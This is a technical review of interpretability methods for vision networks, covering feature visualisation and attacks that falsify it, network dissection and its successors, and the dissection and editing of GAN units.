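Here s is the correlation between a class's optimised images and its photographs, s_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and s_different is the correlation between photographs of different classes. An optimised image of a cat scores 1 if it resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

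The similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

A reviewer wondered whether any unfamiliar image would fail this test, so the researchers computed new baselines from ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of ImageNet's classes, and NINCO, a set of photographs of objects outside those classes. Photographs of the same class in these sets still resembled each other much more than optimised images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not explain the result.

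The comparison may exaggerate the difference, though. It matches activations position by position, so an image that repeats a cat's ear across the frame could score low even if it activates the right channels. Photographs of one class also share backgrounds, such as the sky behind aeroplanes. This raises s_same, but a good visualisation of an aeroplane unit might leave the sky out. These effects probably don't explain scores near 0 in layers that respond to parts of objects, but comparing channels regardless of position would be a better test. The check also covers only class units, while researchers mostly use feature visualisation to study hidden units.

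Passing the check would not prove that an image shows the concept a unit detects, either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. An optimised image of a cow on grass would activate the network much as those photographs do, but it would suggest the wrong concept.

VITAL, Görgün and colleagues' method, would probably score better because it matches the activation statistics of photographs. They found that matching only the first and last blocks of a ResNet50 was enough to produce high-quality images. The check would therefore be fairer on the blocks in between, which that version isn't optimised to match.

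### What the highest and lowest points reveal

Geirhos and colleagues proved that a better search for the image that most activates a unit would not solve the problem. They assume that feature visualisation works perfectly, so that for a unit f it returns the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, along with both activation values. Their theorem concerns how well anyone could use this information to predict f(x), the unit's activation on a new image x.

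The trivial rule of always guessing the value halfway between the lowest and the highest is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error for an arbitrary unit of a neural network. For any rule and any unit, there is another unit with the same highest and lowest points for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

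Two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1 illustrate the proof. Both have their minimum, 0, at x = 0 and their maximum, 1, at x = 1:

- The late riser stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then climbs in a straight line to 1.
- The early riser climbs in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays there.

At x = 0.5 the late riser is 0 and the early riser is 1. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for both, and any other guess is worse for one of them. (Each function reaches one of its extremes at many points, but a very slight slope on the flat stretch would make that extreme unique and barely change the gap.) Knowing that the function never decreases, or that it consists of straight pieces, doesn't help, since both functions have these properties.

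Convexity is a much stronger assumption. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. This rules out the early riser but allows the late riser and the plain diagonal, f(x) = x. At x = 0.5 these two equal 0 and 0.5, so the best guess is 0.25, and convexity lowers the unavoidable error from a half to a quarter of the range. At x = 0.7 the diagonal is 0.7 and the late riser is 0.4, so the extremes don't determine whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

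Optimised images guarantee an exact prediction of a unit's response only if the unit computes a very simple function, such as a constant or a straight line with a single input, whereas an image supplies thousands of inputs. A known limit on how steeply the function can change may also help, if the limit is low enough. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples tend to change less steeply, but Geirhos and colleagues also used silent units to falsify the optimised images of one such network, which lowered its accuracy by 0.14 percentage points.

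### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem shows that misleading alternatives exist, but not how often training produces them. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are realistic because they are so simple. For instance, a ReLU unit computes the late riser when its input has to pass a threshold. But the theorem measures error on the single worst image and allows every possible function, while training on photographs may favour units that are easier to predict. Settling this would require knowing which functions training tends to produce, which the researchers leave as an open problem.

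The 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured in experiments with people suggests that many units in a trained network are predictable from their optimised images, at least for photographs at the extremes. This is compatible with the theorem, which allows a method of prediction to work well on particular units. The experiments provide no evidence about photographs in the middle of the range, where the late and early risers differ most.

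Geirhos and colleagues also tested a consequence of their theory, that units with simpler responses should be easier to interpret. They used 84 units of Inception-V1 whose interpretability to people had been measured in an earlier experiment. They ran gradient ascent from the 20 photographs that most excited each unit and measured how sharply the direction turned from one step to the next. Units with less turning in the first steps tended to be easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36). The correlation was weaker over the full 512 steps, and a second measure, the distance from a straight path, had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). The researchers treat this as very preliminary evidence.

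### Using photographs as well

Supporters of feature visualisation can reply that it is meant to suggest hypotheses, which other methods then test. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert never presented it as sufficient by itself. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploration, not confirmation, and always together with photographs from a dataset. This defence is reasonable, and a score of 82% is good enough for a first guess, but it means that an optimised image alone can't support a claim about what a unit detects.

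Photographs pass the sanity check easily because the network processes them like any other photograph, but Geirhos and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to photographs. Two simple functions can have the same ten highest points and still differ greatly near those points.

Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* that a unit's top photographs can also be falsified. They continued training AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, to keep its final outputs the same while pushing each unit's activation towards zero on the ten photographs that most excited it. They did this for all the units of the fifth convolutional layer at once. In the units they displayed, other photographs, usually from different classes, replaced nearly all of the top five. The network's accuracy fell by less than half a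 percentage point, to 56.2%, and the optimised images hardly changed.

Another version of the attack pushed photographs of goldfish into the top ten for many units. One unit then had mostly goldfish among its top photographs, although its optimised image still suggested cats. A further version targeted 200 units related to people. It made those units' top photographs look more balanced between men and women, but the bias in the classifier's decisions stayed about the same.

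The researchers found little sign that the original meanings had moved to other units, but the attack did change the units themselves. In the fifth layer, the average correlation between a unit's ranking of photographs before and after the first attack was 0.53. The new top photographs therefore partly reflect real changes in the units. The more troubling finding is that units can change this much while the network's labels stay almost the same.

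Comparing a unit's optimised images with the photographs that activate it most can reveal some tampering. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, falsified optimised images without changing a network's architecture, but the top photographs still showed the original concept. The comparison won't catch every attack, because Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, falsified both kinds of image at once.

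Deliberate falsification is mainly a concern for outside auditors, who did not train the network they are inspecting. In one example, Bareeva and colleagues turned the optimised image for a weapon detector's assault-rifle feature into a penguin. The feature still separated photographs of rifles from other photographs perfectly, so an auditor could have discovered what it detected by measuring its response to a broad set of labelled photographs.

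## Network dissection: scoring units against labelled concepts

Network dissection measures a unit's response to tens of thousands of images in which concepts are already marked. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Network Dissection* so that a computer could label every unit in a network without anyone interpreting pictures. A unit's label is the concept whose marked regions overlap best with its activation map. Researchers can use these labels to identify groups of units that matter to a network's decisions, but a label is often only the nearest match in a fixed list of words.

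### The labelled images

The concepts come from Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled", which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. Most labels mark individual pixels. Texture and scene labels apply to whole images, and a program assigned the colours automatically. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". After merging synonyms and dropping labels with fewer than 10 images, the researchers had 1,197 concepts of six types:

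| Type | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

These counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some names belong to more than one type.

### From activation map to label

The procedure for one unit needs no training and no gradients:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
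2. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counting all positions in all images. Each unit has its own threshold because some units respond more strongly than others in general.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image's labels. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, for example, has maps of 14 by 14 values for images of 224 by 224 pixels. Bilinear interpolation fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest values.
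4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
5. Compare the marked pixels with each concept's pixels and calculate the intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both the unit's regions and the concept's) / (pixels in either)

6. Label the unit with the highest-scoring concept, provided its IoU is above 0.04.

Step 5 adds up the pixels over the whole dataset before dividing, and counts only images that have labels of the concept's type. Bau and colleagues call a unit that passes step 6 a detector. To compare layers or networks, they count unique detectors, so ten units labelled "dog" count once.

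### What a score of 0.04 means

The threshold in step 2 limits how high a score can be, so a cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks. Suppose a dataset has one million pixels. A unit is active on 0.5% of them, or 5,000, and a concept that covers 5% takes up 50,000. Even if every active pixel lies on the concept, the IoU is only 5,000 / 50,000 = 0.10. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no unit can reach 0.04 for it. These limits are approximate because the threshold depends on all the images, while the IoU uses only some of them.

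The cut-off is also stricter for common concepts than for rare ones. A unit reaches 0.04 for the concept that covers 5% of the pixels only if about 42% of its active pixels lie on that concept. For a concept that covers 0.5%, 8% is enough.

A unit that fired at random would score at most about 0.005, so a score of 0.04 indicates a real association. The unit may still respond to other things, since for a rare concept 92% of its active pixels could lie elsewhere. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. A cut-off of 0.04 is therefore acceptable for comparing networks, but it is weak support for a claim about a single unit.

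### Checking the labels with people

Bau and colleagues tested the labels on an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes from Places, a large collection of photographs. For each unit, paid raters saw 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted, and said whether a word or phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from network dissection and others from people who had described the same units.

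In the fifth and last convolutional layer, raters judged 71% of the dissection labels descriptive, compared with 91% of the human labels. In the first layer, they judged 37% and 82% descriptive. Both comparisons exclude units for which raters had not accepted any human description (62 of 256 in the fifth layer and 39 of 96 in the first).

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer journal version, breaks the results down by type. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 75% of the labels for object units but only 39% for texture units, compared with 96% of human descriptions of texture units. Part of the problem is that Broden's word list doesn't always have a suitable label. For example, people described one unit as detecting horizontal lines, but its best match in Broden was "crosswalk".

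This kind of check is also too lenient towards general labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that fires for pets. Given six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit fires for the first three. Raters who see only those three will agree that both "pet" and "animal" describe them. IoU gives "pet" a score of 1 but "animal" only 3/6 = 0.5, because "animal" also covers the three pictures that leave the unit inactive. In this respect IoU is better than the human check that Bau and colleagues used to validate it.

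### Comparing networks

Some of the clearest support for the method comes from differences between networks. Bau and colleagues dissected a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs and found almost no colour detectors, as one would expect of a network that never receives colour as input.

Zhou and colleagues followed individual units while they retrained an ImageNet network on scenes. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept. Others switched to a concept that looked similar. For example, a unit that detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. If the labels were arbitrary, it would be hard to explain why they changed sensibly with the training data.

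### Rotating the units

Labelling single units would have little point if arbitrary directions in activation space matched concepts just as well. In 2013, Szegedy and others reported that random combinations of units were as interpretable as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this claim by rotating a layer's activation space.

Suppose unit A detects cats and unit B detects cars. A rotation of 45 degrees replaces them with (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2. Both cats and cars raise the value of the first new unit, while cars raise the value of the second and cats lower it. A later layer can recover A and B from the new values, so the rotation loses no information, but the new units are harder to name.

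Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units of the fifth layer of the Places AlexNet. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If the next layer reverses the rotation, the network's output stays the same. Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers from scratch on rotated activations and reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without rotation.

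Units therefore match Broden's concepts much better than random directions do, and this alignment is separate from how well the network performs. Training can also weaken the alignment without reducing accuracy. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns.

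However, the experiment doesn't show that single units are the best directions to label. A random rotation mixes all 256 units, which makes it a weak baseline, and a direction fitted to one concept might match that concept better than any unit does. The experiment also doesn't show that each unit has only one meaning, because a unit that responds to both cats and cars would count as a detector if it overlapped well enough with either. And since the rotated network gives the same outputs, the number of detectors can't show what the network uses the units for.

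### Removing units from a classifier

In 2020 Bau and colleagues addressed that last point with the ski resort ablations in VGG-16, where removing 20 of a layer's 512 units cut accuracy on that class almost to chance. When they instead kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, compared with 81.4% for the intact network, but accuracy over all 365 classes fell to 2.1%.

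The ski resort class is typical. Averaged over all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class left accuracy at 53.0%, while removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points.

The researchers ranked the units by how much removing each one harmed recognition of the class on the training images, then measured the effect of removing groups of units on separate images. The ranking did not use the concept labels, so it is informative that the top four units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Units that were among the top four for many classes also tended to have higher IoU scores, so there is some link between matching a concept and being useful for classification.

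Bau and colleagues also tested adversarial images. They altered a photograph of a ski resort imperceptibly so that the network labelled it a bedroom. The change made the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees less active and the units for beds, sofas and people's heads more active. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that mattered most for recognising the original class and the false one.

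These experiments show that small groups of units matter to particular classes. They are weaker evidence that the units' labels are correct. Removing a "snow" unit makes the network worse at recognising ski resorts, but this could be because the unit also responds to something else in those photographs, such as bright slopes.

### Do units represent the concepts in their labels?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that the evidence for concepts in single units is weak. In his view, a unit represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and removing the unit takes away the concept's role in the network's predictions. He thinks network dissection does not adequately show either.

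He points out that even the best units on display have an IoU of about 0.30, and that Bau and colleagues never justified the cut-off of 0.04. The low scores are largely a result of the arithmetic above, but the reference labels lower them too. For the 2020 experiments, Bau and colleagues replaced Broden's labels with those of a segmentation model, a network that marks concepts in any image, and raised the share of active positions from 0.5% to 1%. The segmentation model's average IoU for objects is only 23.4%. A low IoU therefore doesn't mean that a unit is a poor detector. Measured against the segmentation model's labels, VGG-16's airplane unit scores only 0.09, but it separates airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy.

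A more serious problem is that a unit's score for the whole dataset hides the images in which it misses the concept. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, calculated the IoU for each image separately and found that the best unit for "dog" scored zero on many pictures of dogs, often because its activation never reached the threshold. This supports Freiesleben's doubt that a labelled unit is reliably active when its concept is present.

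Freiesleben also notes that up to 37 units in a ResNet match "airplane", while only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. That rules out a simple code with one unit per concept, but the units could still be meaningful, because the 37 could respond to different views or parts of an airplane that Broden doesn't label separately.

His main objection concerns the units' function and rests on ablations published in 2018 by Bolei Zhou and others, in which removing units lowered accuracy on a class by about 8% on average. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference. The 2020 results, which he does not discuss, count against that inference, because removing 20 units together brought accuracy on the average class close to chance. Removing one unit would have little effect if others did the same job.

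Even so, the 2020 ablations don't fully meet Freiesleben's standard. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by their effect on a class, whereas he asks about units that share a label. A direct test would remove every unit labelled "airplane", then check whether the network could still recognise airplanes and whether its other abilities were unaffected.

The dependence on a word list is a harder problem, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. If Broden has no label for what a unit detects, the unit gets a low score or a misleading label. Later methods therefore changed what a label can describe, either by combining units or by allowing richer descriptions.

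### Combining units to match a concept

Fong and Vedaldi kept Broden's concepts but represented each one using all the units in a layer, with one learned weight per unit. To decide whether a pixel showed a dog, they added up the weights of the units that were above their thresholds there and converted the sum to a probability. Using a single unit is the special case in which all the other weights are zero.

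On images held back from training, the combination outlined the concept at least as well as the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in AlexNet's first layer and 75.7% in its fifth. For some colours it scored up to four times as high. Most of the concepts on which it did worse had few training images or involved very small objects.

A concept usually needed several units but far from all of them. In the fifth layer, performance at outlining peaked at 16 units for objects and at 8 for parts and materials. Concepts also shared units. One unit was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which suggests a concept such as "torso of a farm animal" that is missing from Broden.

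Fong and Vedaldi measured the outlines only on images that contain the concept, so a combination that also fired in other images would not be penalised. But they also tested detection of whether a concept was present anywhere in an image, and the combination matched or beat the single unit for 85 to 90% of concepts, depending on the layer.

Single-unit labels are still informative in this account, because a label identifies one of the main contributors to a concept, though rarely the only one. For 82% of the concepts in the fifth layer, units with a higher individual IoU also tended to get larger weights.

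### Combining concepts to describe a unit

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, took the opposite approach and described each unit with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are far too many possible formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. The search starts with the 10 best single concepts, extends each with AND, OR or NOT and another concept, keeps the 10 best results, and repeats.

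They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was to be expected, because the search can keep a shorter formula whenever a longer one scores worse. One unit, which network dissection had labelled "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, scored 0.17 with a ten-concept formula. The formula included baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields.

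Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged 69% of them meaningful and 31% polysemantic. This judgement depends on whether the reader notices what the concepts have in common. Mu and Andreas counted "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as meaningful because all three have vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. Someone who missed the rails would have called that unit polysemantic, and people may have misread the cat-and-car unit in *Zoom In* in the same way.

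These formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide the activations into ranges and find a formula for each, so that weak activations get a description too. Beam search can miss the best formula, because it discards concepts that score badly at first but would have worked well in combination. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that is guaranteed to find it. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) removes the need for human labels by having a model mark whatever concepts the user lists.

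### Labels without marked images

CLIP, a network that matches images with text, makes it possible to label units without marked pixels. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) use it to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in a collection. They then record a unit's average activation on each image and choose the word that best fits the images that activate the unit strongly, penalising words that fit most images. Labelling all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 takes four minutes.

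Oikarinen and Weng tested network dissection and CLIP-Dissect on output units, whose correct label is the name of the class. They gave both methods Broden's images and words, and used only the 267 scene classes whose names appear in Broden, so the correct label was always available. Network dissection chose exactly the right name for 43.82% of the units and CLIP-Dissect for 58.05%. Scenes fill the whole image, so this test doesn't measure how well a method locates a concept, which is network dissection's particular strength. CLIP-Dissect averages over positions and can't distinguish an object from its usual surroundings.

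Hidden units have no ground-truth labels, so Oikarinen and Weng judged CLIP-Dissect's labels for 500 randomly chosen units and found that 65.5% were a good match.

MILAN, from Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, writes phrases instead of choosing words. The researchers showed people the 15 images that most excited each of about 20,000 units, with the active regions highlighted, and collected three descriptions per unit. They trained one model to predict the description from the images and another to predict how common a description is in general. MILAN then looks for the description d with the highest score:

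score = log p(d | images) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 given a unit's images and 0.05 in general, while "dogs' ears" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, "animals" scores −1.70 and "dogs' ears" scores −1.14, so MILAN chooses "dogs' ears" although it is slightly less likely given the images alone.

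On networks outside its training data, MILAN's phrases were closer to human descriptions than network dissection's labels were. On an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, for example, MILAN scored 0.38 and network dissection 0.24 on a measure of similarity in meaning. But the human descriptions were based on the same top images, so agreement with them doesn't prove that either is right about the unit's other responses. MILAN also makes clear mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes.

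Hernandez and colleagues then used the descriptions to find units that responded to text in a classifier that had learned to rely on misleading text in its training images. Removing these units made the classifier more accurate on images where the text was wrong. This is closer to what Freiesleben asks for than the ski resort experiment was, because the descriptions determined which units to remove and correctly predicted the effect.

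### How accurate the newer labels are

The latest methods search for a label by trial and error. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose a concept, then generates five pictures of it and measures how strongly they excite the unit. The language model receives the scores so far and proposes another concept, for ten rounds. For one unit, the search began with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the winning labels were not among the 1,000 ImageNet class names the search starts with, which suggests how much a fixed list misses.

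Zaigrajew and colleagues evaluated LINE on *CoSy*, a benchmark from Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024). CoSy generates new pictures from a unit's label and compares the unit's responses to them with its responses to control images. The main measure, AUC, is the chance that a picture of the labelled concept excites the unit more than a control image does. LINE averaged 0.95 over six networks, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect, which uses a language model to summarise captions of the active regions.

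The benchmark favours LINE because both use the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its scores dropped but stayed above those of the other methods. A more basic weakness is that images generated from a label don't show what else activates the unit. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, generated cats will activate it more than control images do, so "cat" will get an excellent score.

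Oikarinen and colleagues turned this concern into two general tests of evaluation measures. They took a correct label and randomly either removed half of the images it applies to or added as many wrong ones. A sound measure should give the altered label a lower score. Only five of 18 measures passed both tests, including IoU. AUC and rating only the most strongly activating images failed. On units with known meanings, the best measure was the plain correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept across all images.

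Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also measured correlation, using real photographs and a model similar to CLIP to judge how well each label fits. LINE came first again overall, with about twice the score of CLIP-Dissect. But Describe-and-Dissect moved from last place to a close second, and beat LINE on both networks trained on scenes. The ranking of labelling methods depends heavily on the measure, and a high AUC alone is weak evidence that a label covers everything a unit responds to.

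Another test used an image model to erase the labelled object from a photograph. When the model erased a steam train from one photograph and a volcano from another, the activations of the units with those labels dropped almost to zero. These are selected examples, and other edits left part of the object in place or added artefacts, which made the results impossible to interpret. A successful edit shows that the unit was responding to the train in that photograph, but a unit that responds to both trains and something unrelated would pass the same test.

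## Dissecting and editing GANs

Network dissection needs images in which the concepts are already labelled, but a GAN's images are new and have no labels. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues used a second network to label them. They then switched units on and off and measured how much of each object appeared or disappeared. Many objects were each controlled by a small group of units. But a unit can match an object closely without being the only unit that produces it, and forcing the unit on doesn't always make the object appear.

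### Marking concepts in generated pictures

The second network is a segmentation model trained on photographs of scenes. It recognises 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Bau and colleagues also split each object's region into top, bottom, left and right halves, to find units that specialise in part of an object. For each random input, they recorded one layer's activation maps and ran the segmentation model on the generated image. They then used the results to calculate each unit's IoU with each concept.

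They also changed the threshold above which a unit counts as active. The fixed threshold of the 2017 method keeps the score low for any concept that covers a large area. For GANs, the researchers chose a separate threshold for each pairing of a unit and a concept, the one that maximises the information quality ratio:

information quality ratio = I / H

For any pixel, we can ask whether the unit's activation is above its threshold there and whether the concept is present. The joint entropy H measures the total uncertainty about the two answers, and the mutual information I measures how much knowing one answer reduces the uncertainty about the other. The ratio I/H is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

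Suppose trees cover 10% of the pixels. At a high threshold, a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels, all of them tree pixels. The IoU is 0.05 and the ratio is about 0.03, because the unit is inactive on most tree pixels. At a lower threshold, the unit is active on 10% of the pixels, and four fifths of those are tree pixels. The IoU rises to 8/12 = 0.67 and the ratio to about 0.38, so the method picks the lower threshold.

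This version therefore gives higher scores than the 2017 version, and the two sets of scores are not comparable. One unit in a dining-room GAN matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. Bau and colleagues went back to a fixed threshold in their 2020 experiments.

### The average causal effect

To measure what the units cause, Bau and colleagues ablated and inserted whole sets of them. Insertion sets each unit to a constant k, its average activation at places where the concept appears. The segmentation model then measures the concept's area in both pictures, and the difference gives the average causal effect:

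average causal effect = (area after insertion − area after ablation) / normal area

Suppose trees cover 6% of the pixels in the unmodified images, 12% after insertion and 3% after ablation. The effect is (12 − 3) / 6 = 1.5, so switching the units from off to on increases the tree area by 1.5 times its normal size. Dividing by the normal area makes effects comparable between rare and common objects.

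This number combines the results of ablation and insertion, so showing that a set of units is necessary for an object requires the ablation result by itself. The effect would still be 1.5 if ablation left the trees' area at 6% and insertion raised it to 15%, even though the generator could draw its usual trees without those units. It would also be 1.5 if ablation removed every tree and insertion raised the area to 9%, in which case the trees would depend entirely on those units.

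### Finding a set of units

Most objects depend on more than one unit, and a layer of 512 units contains more than 10³⁵ different sets of 20. Since nobody can test them all, Bau and colleagues gave each unit a degree of intervention, α, between 0 and 1, and optimised all 512 values together:

1. Start with each unit's α in proportion to its IoU with the concept, so that the best-matching unit has an α of 1.
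2. Choose positions where the concept is present, and an equal share where it is absent but would appear if every unit were forced on.
3. For a partial ablation, multiply each unit's activation by 1 − α. For a partial insertion, replace the activation r with αk + (1 − α)r.
4. Measure the concept's area in both pictures, and adjust the α values by gradient steps to increase the difference. A penalty on the overall size of α favours small sets.
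5. At the end, keep the 20 largest values and set the rest to zero.

For example, if a unit has r = 2, k = 10 and α = 0.3, partial ablation lowers its activation to 1.4 and partial insertion raises it to 4.4. Because α can take any value between 0 and 1, the optimisation can follow a gradient, which it couldn't do if each unit were simply in or out of the set.

Step 2 matters for rare objects. A door covers little of a church picture, and most positions in the sky would provide no information about which units draw doors.

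### What the units match

In the kitchen GAN, the number of object and part concepts with a matching unit peaked at layer 5 of 15. Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that this layer had 19 units for objects, 41 for parts of objects, one for a material and six for colours. The matched concepts also reflected the training pictures. Kitchen GANs had units for stoves and cabinets, and a conference-room GAN had separate units for people's heads and bodies.

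Bau and colleagues compared three versions of Progressive GAN. Giving the discriminator statistics about whole batches of images raised the number of concepts with matching units by more than 40%. Normalising the activations at each pixel increased the number of matching units by 19%. The images also became more realistic, but three models are too few to establish that better generators have more interpretable units.

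To check the labels, the researchers collected 3,728 human descriptions of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room GAN. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of these a confident label, and most raters judged 149 of those labels accurate. This success rate is high, but it covers only 30% of the layer's units, all of which people had already found easy to describe.

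The five errors had a common cause. The raters saw only the 20 pictures that activated a unit most, while the program counted activations over 1,000 pictures. For one unit, the raters wrote "sofa" and the program chose "ceiling". Each label describes part of what the unit does, but the program's label may better describe its usual behaviour, even though the raters counted it as wrong.

Another 47 units had a clear meaning to people but no confident automatic label. One consistently matched the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, a category the segmentation model lacks. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that a unit has no clear meaning.

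The segmentation model can also detect concepts that aren't there when the pictures look unlike the photographs it was trained on. In distorted bedrooms from an older GAN, it detected sky, ground and buildings, and several units received those labels. Though confident, the labels reflected the segmentation model's errors rather than anything the generator represented. Ignoring units that were most active on the least realistic pictures removed these spurious labels.

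### Units that produce flaws

Some units are most active in pictures with obvious flaws, called artifacts. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most activated each of 512 units and picked out 20 artifact units in about ten minutes. Switching those units off lowered FID, a measure of the distance between generated pictures and real photographs, from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for pictures made with the random units off.

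This is good evidence that those units cause the flaws. It doesn't measure how much the generator's typical output improved, because the FID test used 10,000 pictures in which the artifact units were highly active. The exact figures are also uncertain. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a summary of the same work, gives an FID of 52.87 before the repair and 32.11 after, and a preference of 79.0%. It doesn't explain the difference, but the relative drop in FID is similar, at 39% instead of 37%.

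Bau and colleagues also tried to find artifact units automatically. For each unit, they took the 10,000 images out of 200,000 that activated it most and calculated their FID. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were also among those the researchers had picked by eye.

In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) tested this automatic method on three Progressive GANs and proposed an alternative. They sorted 2,000 generated pictures into normal and flawed, and trained a classifier on these and real photographs. They used a heat map of the regions behind the classifier's decision as a rough outline of each flaw, and ranked units by their IoU with those outlines. Their second version weakened the highest-ranking units across the first six layers instead of switching off units in a single layer.

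The table shows FID for 1,000 flawed pictures from each model, before and after the repairs. Lower is better.

| Repair | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units off | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID off | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units that overlap the flaws off | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Overlapping units weakened in several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
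| Normal pictures, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The original automatic method improved images of churches and bedrooms but made faces worse than random ablation did. One reason is that a high FID doesn't always indicate a flaw. The unit with the fifth-worst score in the church model was most active on pictures that looked natural. A set of pictures that all contain the same ordinary object can also be far from the average photograph.

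Several units also contributed to each kind of flaw. In one church picture, neither automatic ranking removed a texture error, because the top 20 units didn't include all of those responsible. Switching off 15 units chosen by hand removed it. Switching off more units removed more of a flaw but also damaged the trees and the building. Even with the best method, people called only about half of the corrected pictures normal, and the method sometimes removed a person's glasses when the flaw was in the background. "Artifact unit" therefore describes a unit's most visible effect, and the same unit may also help to draw legitimate parts of a picture.

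Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, searched for artifact-generating units without labelled flaws. They varied the generator's random input and looked for units that were active only within a narrow range around the original input. Weakening 100 such units made flawed faces, cars and cats more realistic. The realism score improved more for Progressive GAN's bedrooms and churches, where the flaws were more severe.

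### Objects that resist removal

In generated images of conference rooms, switching off 20 units chosen for each object removed most of the people, curtains and windows. Doing the same for tables and chairs made them smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them. Windows were harder to remove from bedrooms, where some shrank and similar-looking objects, such as paintings, replaced others.

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when nearly all the training pictures of a room type contain it. Conference rooms nearly always have chairs, and bedrooms nearly always have windows, so the generator may have learned to draw these objects even when a few units are removed. This fits the difference between bedrooms and conference rooms, but the limit of 20 units could explain it more simply. In one layer of the dining-room GAN, 31 units matched tables or their parts, and in one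 layer of the living-room GAN, 65 matched sofas. If the conference-room model also has many units for tables, removing 20 would leave plenty to draw them.

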